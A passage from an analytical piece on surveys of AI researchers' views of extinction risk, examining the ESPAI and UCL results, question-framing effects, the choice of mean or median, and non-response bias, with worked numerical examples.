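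The team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team excluded people who hadn't clicked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260 responses for analysis. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and a similar share said their job mostly involved AI.

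The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and 3,718 wrote something. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The table shows the five most common worries and four with some connection to loss of control or extinction.

| Category | Share of answers (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
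| Malicious use | 10.6 | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9 | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8 | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1 | Replacement of human labour |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4 | Misunderstanding by non-experts |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
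| Existential risk | 3.4 | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 3 percent of AI researchers, about 126 people, named existential risk as a worry. Even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people) was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of other respondents.

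The 3 percent figure partly reflects how finely the UCL team divided the answers. The direct ESPAI questions combine extinction with disempowerment, and one is about losing control of AI. The UCL survey splits these worries into three categories: existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment. Together they cover 4 to 8.4 percent of answers, depending on how many answers belong to more than one category. But merging categories would also raise the percentages for other worries. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

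The survey also asked respondents to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and 87 percent said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought they were roughly equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. It would be equally accurate to group the 33 percent with those who saw more risks and report that 42 percent of researchers think the risks are at least as great as the benefits.

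Tech Brew notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinion may have changed since. In mid-2024, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved, but both measure researchers' concern without requiring a probability.

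### How 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

The UCL result of 3 percent is a share of people, while the ESPAI median of 5 percent is the probability of an event, so the two don't contradict each other. Asking people only what worries them most also leaves out their other worries, however serious.

Suppose that each of 100 researchers sees a 5 percent chance of extinction from AI and is nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with misinformation. If they worry most about the most likely harm, all of them will name misinformation as their top concern and none will name extinction. If they worry most about the worst possible outcome, all of them will name extinction. The median probability of extinction is 5 percent in both cases, so the share who name extinction is almost no evidence of the probability they would give it.

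The ESPAI respondents were most concerned about false information, yet their median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent. The 87 percent is also compatible with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, since many of the ESPAI's optimists put the risk at least that high.

Yet people on both sides have used one kind of result as if it settled the other. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding for the UCL team, wrote about the 3 percent in an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. It contrasts the survey's findings with prominent people who casually cite "probabilities of doom". But many researchers could be concerned about extinction without it being their greatest worry. Karanam partly recognises this, writing that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about alignment or control.

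If Anyone Builds It's page on expert opinion goes straight from the 48 percent figure for 2022 to the statement that concern about an unprecedented disaster is "widespread in this field". A probability question doesn't show where a danger ranks among researchers' worries, but a reader might conclude from the page that extinction is what they worry about most.

The UCL result is some evidence that extinction isn't at the front of most researchers' minds, but much weaker evidence that they would give it less than a 5 percent chance if asked. A better argument that the two results contradict each other starts from expected deaths. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the other risks in the UCL survey could cause, so someone who really believed in that chance might be expected to name extinction first. Since so few did, people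 who give 5 percent may not act or feel as if they believed it. But people don't usually rank their worries by expected deaths, and a smoker may know that the habit could well be fatal and still worry most about the rent.

### Grace's defence of asking for guesses

Katja Grace thinks the survey should ask researchers for their guesses, but she concedes much of the critics' case. On the AI Impacts page about the survey's methods, she writes that the guesses are probably not a reliable forecast, and that they vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate.

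Grace's main reason is that policy already depends on guesses. A government that decides to rush or regulate a technology has guessed at the benefits and harms, even if nobody has written the guess down. Grace would prefer trustworthy quantitative models. Where none exist, she argues, the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than policymakers' own unacknowledged guesses.

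Grace's argument shows that a decision-maker can't avoid guessing, which is a good answer to the advice that policymakers should ignore such numbers. A government that follows Narayanan and Kapoor and rejects restrictions is also betting that the risk is low enough to do without them. But the argument doesn't show that 5 percent is a better guess than 0.5 percent, or that AI researchers are the right people to ask.

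Her other reason is that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The UCL survey supports her, since about 126 researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry without being prompted. Their answers are enough to refute the claim without any probability estimates.

Grace and Dietterich also agree that the next step should be more dedicated analysis of the dangers. AI Impacts recommends responding to the survey with such analysis, done urgently, rather than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich wants funding for the same kind of work. They disagree about whether publishing rough numbers in the meantime helps bring that about.

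### Reading the numbers as opinions

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about measuring risk, so it is a weak objection to reporting only what researchers think. A poll can show that most voters expect a recession even if none of them can forecast one. Similarly, "half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more" can be true even if there are no comparable past cases or tested theory to base a probability on. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use. They think the figures reflect how worried different groups are, and they say "so be it" if experts use them only to signal that they think the risk is significant.

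This defence works well for the median and the threshold share, which describe a group. It is much weaker for the mean when it is presented as the probability that a reader should adopt, because that use treats the answers as evidence about the world, which the critics deny they are. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to "nearly one-in-six" than to "half of respondents said 5 percent or more", although both come from the same 1,321 answers.

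Dietterich's complaint also applies to reports of opinion, because a figure made up on the spot may not reflect a settled belief. If small changes in wording greatly change the answers, the numbers are a poor record even of what respondents believe.

The choice of question also affects the headline. AI Impacts wanted to know how seriously researchers take extinction and asked for its probability. The UCL team wanted to show the variety of researchers' concerns and asked them to describe one worry in their own words. Both questions were reasonable, but each favoured the kind of headline its team went on to write.

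Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers are even a good way to signal concern. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent, a figure that many experts would consider terrifying. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer plain words, and call the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it.

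Words, by contrast, can be too vague. "Concerned" could describe a researcher who sees a one-in-a-million risk or one who expects a catastrophe. The ESPAI answers, reported with their spread, at least distinguish between the two. They show that many researchers say the risk is far from negligible, and that most of them still think a catastrophe is unlikely. Neither a public statement nor a list of worries could establish this.

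## How much the wording of the question moves the answer

If many researchers make up their figures on the spot, as Dietterich suspects, small changes to a question should change their answers. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by the wording or format of what is meant to be the same question. The ESPAI is well suited to measuring these effects because it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. In 2023, the mean answers to its four questions about extinction or similar outcomes ranged from 9 to 19.4 percent. Two nearly equivalent questions about timing produced forecasts 69 years apart.

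### A narrower question with a higher answer

Researchers who saw the general question, about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2. Those who saw the loss-of-control question gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.4. Yet losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause a catastrophe. A war fought with AI-designed weapons is another, and people could stay in control of the AI throughout. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it:

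P(catastrophe from loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

Anyone who answers 10 percent to the narrower question has to answer at least 10 percent to the broader one. No respondent broke this rule, because nobody saw both questions. But the groups that saw each question were random samples of the same respondents, so neither the median nor the mean should have been higher for the narrower question.

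The shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more were close enough for chance to explain the difference. The means are a better test. The standard error of the gap between them combines the standard errors of the two groups:

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The gap is 3.2 points with a margin of error of 2.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey had a gap of 4.8 points in the same direction, but its margin was more than 5 because it had so few answers. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a margin of 2.1. The effect is probably real, but much smaller than the doubling of the median suggests.

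One likely cause is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to rate a specific story as more probable than a general event that includes it. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" had to think of their own story of how extinction might happen, but the phrase "inability to control" suggested one. Some respondents may also have been consistent but read the question differently. If they took the loss of control as given, they would have estimated the probability of extinction after control is lost, which can easily be higher.

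This result complicates an argument that AI Impacts makes from the three direct questions. One group's median was 5 percent for the next 100 years, and another's was at least 5 percent for loss of control alone. The total risk includes both, so AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher must put it at 5 percent or more. The argument works if people answer coherently. But by the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median of 10 percent implies a total of at least 10 percent, a stronger conclusion than the one AI Impacts draws. The group asked about the total gave a median of 5 percent.

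### Adding a deadline

The median answer was 5 percent with or without the 100-year deadline. The mean was 14.4 percent with the deadline and 16.2 percent without it, a gap of 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error of 2.1. The effect is clearer in the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more, which was 41 percent with the deadline and 47 percent without it, a gap of 6 points with a margin of error just under 5.

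Taken literally, the two means imply that almost nine tenths of the risk falls in the coming century. Respondents could reasonably believe this if they expect machines to outperform people within a few decades and the danger to come soon afterwards. But the answers would look much the same if most respondents had paid little attention to the deadline. The 2023 survey did not include a version of the question with a ten-year deadline, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations because anyone who noticed the deadline should give a much lower figure.

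### One outcome or five

The five-outcome question had the lowest mean, at 9 percent for the worst outcome. Almost the same people answered both kinds of question, and the gap is far larger than sampling error. For 2,704 answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 9, the margin of error is at most 1.1 points.

The gap goes in an unexpected direction, because two features of the five-outcome question should raise its answers. It assumes that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could cover more than the outcomes in the direct questions. Respondents can give a higher answer to the general question without contradicting themselves in only a few ways, for example if they believe that a weaker AI system may destroy humanity before such machines exist. Otherwise, the format of the question probably explains the gap.

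A well-known effect of format is **partition dependence**, the tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever categories a question lists. People who are unsure start from an equal split and adjust it, usually too little. A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average, where *w* is the weight on the equal split:

answer = w × (100 ÷ number of categories) + (1 − w) × considered judgement

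An equal split gives each outcome 20 percent when there are five outcomes and 50 percent when there are two, as in a direct question about whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose a researcher's considered judgement is 5 percent and the weight on the equal split is one fifth. The model then predicts an answer of 4 + 4 = 8 percent to the five-outcome question and 10 + 4 = 14 percent to a direct question. Partition dependence therefore raises low answers in both formats, but more in direct questions.

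The number of bad outcomes on the list matters too. If AI Impacts had split the worst outcome into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other disasters, the list would have seven categories, three of them extremely bad. Spreading the probability equally across the list would then give those three 43 percent together, instead of 20 percent for the single worst outcome, although the question would cover the same futures.

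A weight of 24 percent on an equal split and a considered judgement of 5.5 percent would reproduce the means of both the five-outcome question and the general question. Both published means would then be too high, with the five-outcome mean closer to the considered judgement. The model also fits the thinner upper tail on the five-outcome question, because an equal split gives each outcome 20 percent, which lowers the answer of anyone whose considered judgement is above that.

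The model can't be right for everyone, though. With a weight of 24 percent, nobody could answer less than 12 percent on the general question, but at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less. Perhaps the equal split strongly affects people who have no idea and hardly affects the rest.

The 2022 results are a bigger problem for the idea that the number of categories caused the 7-point gap in 2023. The five-outcome question had the same categories in 2022, but its mean was 14 percent, close to the 15.7 percent on the general question. The 2022 figures are imprecise, but the difference between the years suggests that something else contributed. The new order of the questions may have played a part. In 2023, the five-outcome question was on the third page and the direct questions came at the end of a survey that took about a quarter of an hour, so respondents had spent longer thinking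 about advanced AI before answering the direct questions. The five-outcome question also makes people consider good futures before they settle on a figure for the worst one, while a direct question mentions only catastrophe.

The medians show little of this variation. They were 5 percent on three of the four questions, and AI Impacts describes the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance as robust to changes in the question. This is correct, since at least half of the respondents to each question answered 5 percent or more. But medians tend to stay at round numbers, so a stable median is weak evidence that wording has little effect. The highest of the four means is more than twice the lowest.

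### What "disempowerment" adds to "extinction"

The three direct questions vary the cause and the deadline, but the outcome is always extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nobody has measured how much the mention of disempowerment raises the answers, because AI Impacts didn't ask a random group about extinction alone.

Logically, adding a second outcome can only raise the probability. How much it should rise depends on what respondents think "disempowerment" means, which the survey doesn't define. The words "similarly permanent and severe" rule out a temporary or partial loss of power, but it's unclear whether they cover a dictator using AI to rule everyone else forever, since one human would still have power. If AI systems ran the world kindly and people lived comfortably with no say in it, some respondents would call that severe disempowerment and others would call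 it a good outcome.

The last case could explain part of the gap between the direct and the five-outcome questions. A researcher who expects a comfortable future under the control of machines could give a high answer to the general question and still put most of the probability on "on balance good". The two answers would be consistent, and the direct answers would be higher without any framing effect.

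"Disempowerment" also has milder meanings. The UCL team used it for worries about losing agency or meaning through automation. Grace and colleagues found that 47 percent of ESPAI respondents thought the prospect of near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless warranted substantial or extreme concern. A respondent with that worry in mind could give a fairly high figure on a direct question without expecting anyone to die.

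Katja Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. She cites respondents' written comments and her own experience that AI researchers often express more concern about things other than extinction. She acknowledges that this evidence is thin.

Because the answers to the direct questions are close to those on the five-outcome question, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. The means don't support this well. If extinction and disempowerment are part of the worst outcome, they can't be more probable than the whole, but the general question has a mean of 16.2 percent and the worst outcome a mean of 9 percent. We therefore can't use these means to work out what share of the worst outcome they represent.

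### Decades of difference in the timing questions

The ESPAI's questions about when AI will reach human-level performance show larger framing effects. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

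The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance of each.

| Machines can do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

In every survey, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later. As with the loss-of-control question, the answers are in an order that the definitions don't allow, but the gap here is far larger.

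Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but the two sets of questions differ in more than one word. Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may lead them to give a later date for all occupations. In 2023, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

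In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add two explanations based on test interviews. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. They may also estimate when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to think about what is feasible.

A third way of estimating the date suggests that the occupation forecast is the outlier. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. At a constant pace, an area that had come 40 percent of the way in ten years would take 25 years in total. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the task forecast and far from the 93 in the occupation forecast. Grace and colleagues warn that human-level performance in separate research areas isn't the same as human-level performance at everything, so the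 comparison is rough.

The timing questions also came in two formats. About half of the respondents were asked for the number of years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The others were asked for the probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In the 2023 task forecast, the first format gave a 50 percent chance in 17 years and the second in 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

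These forecasts come from curves fitted to the answers, but the effect is just as clear in the raw data. Adamczewski reports the median answers for each combination of wording and format.

| Machines can do | Fixed in the question | Median answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Every task | Periods | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
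| Every occupation | Probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
| Every occupation | Periods | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

The first and last rows both include a figure for 50 years. The typical researcher asked about tasks saw a 90 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task by then, while the typical researcher asked about occupations saw a 10 percent chance that they will be able to do every occupation. Each researcher was randomly assigned one of these questions.

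The question's format also affects answers about single occupations. When respondents gave a probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median was 50 percent. When they gave the year for a 50 percent chance, about 85 percent of them named 2043 or earlier. Retail sales is a familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" and "every occupation" can't fully explain the effect of the format.

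Adamczewski sees reason to hesitate before calling such a wide range of answers disagreement among experts. Part of the range comes from framing, and a purist could say that expert opinion on the question is undefined or unstable. He still prefers to combine the task and occupation answers into one forecast, because readers who see two dates can pick the one that fits what they already believe. His combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance by 2073, which is a reasonable compromise for a headline but doesn't resolve the contradiction between the two results.

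Comparisons over time are safer if the wording stays the same, because a biased question can still show a change of opinion when the bias stays about the same. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year gap between the two question formats. But even the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

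Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In the 2023 survey, 1,329 people answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half saw a list of examples that included research on bias in AI systems, and half saw the list without that example. Their average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The wording may have had little effect because the change was small and respondents chose from five options between "much less" and "much more". Opinions about priorities may also be steadier than estimates of dates and probabilities.

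### Asking for odds

The largest known framing effect on extinction estimates comes from outside the ESPAI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the risk of human extinction. The institute also put some of the same questions to college graduates alongside the tournament, most of them from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams.

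The tournament report by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) describes an experiment with college graduates. Some gave their estimates as percentages, as in the tournament. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave estimates as "1-in-X". Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

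Readers who have summarised the experiment give a median of 5 percent (1 in 20) in the percentage format and either 1 in 15 million or 1 in 30 million in the odds format. The first odds figure is 750,000 times lower than 5 percent, which matches "nearly six orders of magnitude", and the second is 1.5 million times lower. These readers describe the figures as estimates of extinction from any cause, while Grace and colleagues say the question was about AI.

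The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Readers debated this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought the format alone was enough to explain the difference, because people usually see percentages for events such as elections, where the chances are between 5 and 95 percent, and see long odds for events such as lotteries. As a result, 0.1 percent sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are equal. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed an experiment to test this. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003 percent chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

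An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader objected that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the effect on specialists were a factor of ten thousand instead of a million, an estimate of 5 percent would still become 1 in 200,000.

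In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute said it planned to research better ways of eliciting low probabilities. Grace writes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. An effect this large, from a single experiment on non-specialists, needs replication before anyone applies it to AI researchers.

She gives several reasons for doubting that it explains the ESPAI's median of 5 percent. The first is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good answer to the idea that respondents round up tiny numbers, but the experiment suggests that something other than rounding affects the answers. Its two groups presumably had similar beliefs, and the typical person in the percentage group did answer 5 percent.

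Her second reason is more persuasive. If respondents who answer 5 percent really mean a tiny fraction of a percent, she asks, what do those who answer 10 or 50 percent mean? Many respondents gave such answers, and it would be strange if all of them were confused and meant minuscule risks. It would also be strange if many respondents truly put the risk above 10 percent and hardly any put it around 5.

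Grace also argues that if examples of other improbable events have a lasting effect, people who think longer about AI should come across such examples and lower their estimates. In the ESPAI, people who had thought more gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although worry may have led them to think about the subject. One table in the journal version shows a much larger difference, but it conflicts with a median reported in the same appendix. In the table, 71 percent of people who had thought a lot gave the worst outcome more than 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. The appendix gives a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more, so either that median or the 71 percent must be wrong.

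Finally, she argues that even if the effect were replicated, it wouldn't show that the lower answers are better. Someone who has just read about lightning may choose an X by asking whether extinction feels more or less likely than a lightning strike, and that feeling is no better founded than the one behind an answer of 5 percent. The experiment is a reason to distrust both formats when people have no evidence to work from.

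If the odds format did affect AI researchers, how much each statistic changed would depend on whose answers changed. In the ten invented answers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent), suppose that everyone who answered 5 percent or less switched to one in several million. The median would fall from 5 percent to practically zero, while the mean would fall only from 16.3 to 15 percent and the share at 10 percent or more would stay at 40 percent. The median would change most, even though it resists extreme answers, because many of the answers around it are 5 percent or less, where the odds format seems most likely to make a difference.

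### Wording, statistic and sample compared

The table compares the main sources of variation in the 2023 results. The last column shows how much the choice between mean and median matters for each question.

| Question | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Margin of error of the mean (points) | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question, worst outcome | 5 | 9 | at most 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100-year question | 5 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
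| General question | 5 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Loss-of-control question | 10 | 19.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Reporting the mean instead of the median for the same question multiplies the figure by between 1.8 and 3.2. Changing the question while keeping the same statistic can double the median or slightly more than double the mean. Sampling error moves the mean by about a tenth of its value. Among the wordings AI Impacts has tried, the choice of statistic therefore matters a little more than the wording, and both matter far more than sampling error. A writer can report a figure as low as 5 percent or as high as 19.4 percent by choosing the question and the statistic.

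This ranking depends on the wordings being so similar. The three direct questions share most of their words and all ask for a percentage. AI Impacts tried bigger changes on the timing questions, and the median probability for a date 50 years away ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Those odds differ by a factor of 81, compared with a factor of 2.4 between the lowest and highest means on extinction. If the odds format lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor even a thousandth as large as in the experiment with college graduates, wording would matter more than anything else in the table.

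Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question greatly alter the answers, even the average answer is not an accurate guide to the truth.

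## Whether the respondents speak for AI researchers

About 17 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2022 survey, and 15 percent took the 2023 one. Even if the questions were well worded, the results could mislead if the researchers who answered differ in opinion from those who did not, an error called non-response bias. For example, researchers who fear what AI might do may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than those who find the subject silly.

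The ESPAI also covers only some of the people who might count as AI researchers. Grace and colleagues invited only published authors, so even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have missed engineers who build AI systems at companies but don't publish.

### Declining the survey and skipping a question

*Unit non-response* is when someone never takes part in a survey, and *item non-response* is when someone takes part but leaves a question blank. Critics of the ESPAI often confuse the two, and only unit non-response is a serious worry for the 2023 results. According to AI Impacts, 97 percent of that year's respondents answered the five-outcome question, and nearly as many answered a direct extinction question. The most frequently skipped question asked how many years it will take until machines can do an AI researcher's job, and 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

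Few respondents answered each direct question because the questions were assigned at random, not because people were reluctant to answer. The small number of answers widens the margin of error, but random assignment can't favour worried people, so it doesn't push the results up or down.

AI Impacts takes the low drop-out rate as evidence that few researchers refuse surveys that ask about extinction. Grace argues that if many did, many would also have quit on reaching those questions, and almost nobody did. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who is ten minutes into a survey and expects $50 for it has good reason to finish, while ignoring an email takes no effort.

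Some people also opened the survey but left before answering anything. They could view three pages without answering, and the third mentions extinction. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left at this stage, or 18 people for every 100 who stayed. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small, because many of them probably never reached the third page. The response figures support this view, since adding these people to the five-outcome question would lower its median below 5 percent only if more than nine in ten of them would have answered below 5 percent, compared with 42 percent of those who stayed.

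Some researchers refuse to respond because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. Grace inferred from a "tiny informal poll" that such refusals could account for about 10 percent of non-respondents. She doubts the share is that high, and adds that the effect would be small even if it were.

She is right if most non-respondents resemble the people who replied. If 10 percent of non-respondents (8.5 percent of everyone invited) would have answered zero and the rest resemble the respondents, the mean on the general question would fall from 16.2 to 14.8 percent, and the share answering 10 percent or more would fall from 47 to 43 percent. The median on the five-outcome question would still be 5 percent. But the calculation assumes that nine tenths of the non-respondents resemble the respondents, which is the point in dispute.

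### What AI Impacts did to limit the bias

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It linked to earlier surveys, which don't feature extinction prominently either. Some recipients will have recognised the organisers and guessed that the survey would ask about risk. AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, which suggests that its reputation made little difference. The 2016 survey, which few people could have heard of in advance, had a slightly higher response rate than the 2023 survey and the same median of 5 percent for the worst outcome.

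This protection probably weakens with every round. The 2016 survey was among the most discussed papers of 2017, and the 2022 results appeared in the New York Times. A researcher who gets an invitation today may already know the survey for its question about extinction risk.

Payment counters the bias differently, by attracting people who don't care about the subject. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Without such efforts, a survey depends more on enthusiasts. The ESPAI still has some enthusiasts. Grace recalls that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received their invitations.

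The organisers then looked up demographic details for a large number of people who hadn't replied, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded at 66 percent of the average rate, and those who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women made up about 10 percent of the people invited and so about 7 percent of respondents. Even if their mean answer had been ten points below the men's, including women in proportion to their share of the people invited would have lowered the overall mean by only a third of a point. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, at 84 percent of the average rate. Their median answers for extinction or disempowerment were higher, so their underrepresentation makes the published answers slightly too low.

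AI Impacts' best evidence against a bias toward worried researchers comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options from "very little" to "a great deal". Some chose "very little" or "a little", which meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the direct extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely thought about the danger are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it.

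At the other end of the scale, 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought about it a great deal, which gives a rough upper limit on how many work on AI safety. Even if all of them gave high answers and an unbiased survey would have included none of them, removing them would leave the median on the five-outcome question at 5 percent and lower the share answering 10 percent or more on the general question from 47 to 41 percent. The headline figures therefore can't be the result of too many AI safety researchers responding.

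### What these checks can't exclude

Comparing demographic groups shows whether women, professors or graduates of Asian universities replied in proportion to their numbers, but not whether the members of each group who replied think like those who didn't. Nobody has asked a sample of non-respondents for their probability estimates.

The result for people who had thought little about the subject rules out large numbers of campaigners, but a milder selection could affect this group too. A survey about "the future of AI progress" appeals more to someone who expects AI to go far than to someone who considers superhuman machines a fantasy, even if neither has thought much about extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey of AI researchers, respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits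 than risks. They were also more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. This suggests that if the ESPAI attracted believers in powerful AI, its figures would be too high for both the best and the worst outcomes.

If the more worried half of researchers were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the other half, the median for all researchers on the five-outcome question would be below 5 percent. That difference in response rates is smaller than the one between the average researcher and the average woman researcher. None of AI Impacts' checks could reliably detect a gap of this size between people of different opinions.

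### How the same bias changes each summary

Suppose that researchers who would answer 10 percent or more are *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else, and that they make up a share *s* of the respondents. Dividing their number by *r* gives their share of everyone invited:

true share = (s ÷ r) ÷ (s ÷ r + 1 − s)

If 40 percent of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as others, the true share is about 18 percent (13.3 ÷ 73.3).

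Under the same assumption, six of the ten invented answers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent) are below 10 and stand for three researchers each, while the other four stand for one each. The answers of these 22 researchers add up to 189, so the mean falls from 16.3 to 8.6 percent. The median falls from 5 to 2 percent, because six researchers answer 0, three answer 1 and three answer 2, which makes the eleventh and twelfth answers both 2.

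The table repeats the calculation for other response patterns. Its last three columns give the figures for everyone invited, in percent.

| Researchers at 10% or more were | True share at 10% or more | True median | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to respond | 57 | 10 | 22.4 |
| Equally likely | 40 | 5 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31 | 5 | 13.0 |
| Twice as likely | 25 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
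| Three times as likely | 18 | 2 | 8.6 |

The median's resistance to extreme answers doesn't protect it from non-response bias, which changes how many people fall on each side of the middle. In the last row, the median falls by a larger proportion than the mean does. It stays the same at a factor of 1.5 only because the list contains two answers of 5.

If instead only the researcher who said 80 percent belonged to a group three times as likely to respond, the mean for everyone invited would be just under 12 percent and the share at 10 percent or more would be 36 percent, while the median would stay at 5. A higher response rate among a few very alarmed people therefore mainly distorts the mean, whereas a slight general lean towards worry among respondents can distort all three summaries. AI Impacts' checks are good at ruling out the first problem but poor at ruling out the second.

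If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, correcting for this would reduce the share at 10 percent or more on the general question from 47 to 23 percent, and the mean from 16.2 to between 8 and 11 percent. The median on the five-outcome question would drop below 5 percent. But a factor of three is hard to believe. If 40 percent of respondents were worried and the response rate was 15 percent, a third of the worried researchers and only a ninth of the others must have replied to an email that didn't mention risk. Factors below 1.5 are easier to imagine, and they would still leave about a third of researchers at 10 percent or more on the general question.

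### Comparing response rates

AI Impacts defends its 15 percent response rate by comparing it with other surveys. Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26 percent. Rates tended to be lower when the organisers invited more people. Hamilton's results suggest a rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and the ESPAI did fairly well by that standard.

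Grace also compares it with the UCL survey, whose response rate she gives as 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because the 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey and the 4 percent includes only those whose answers the team analysed.

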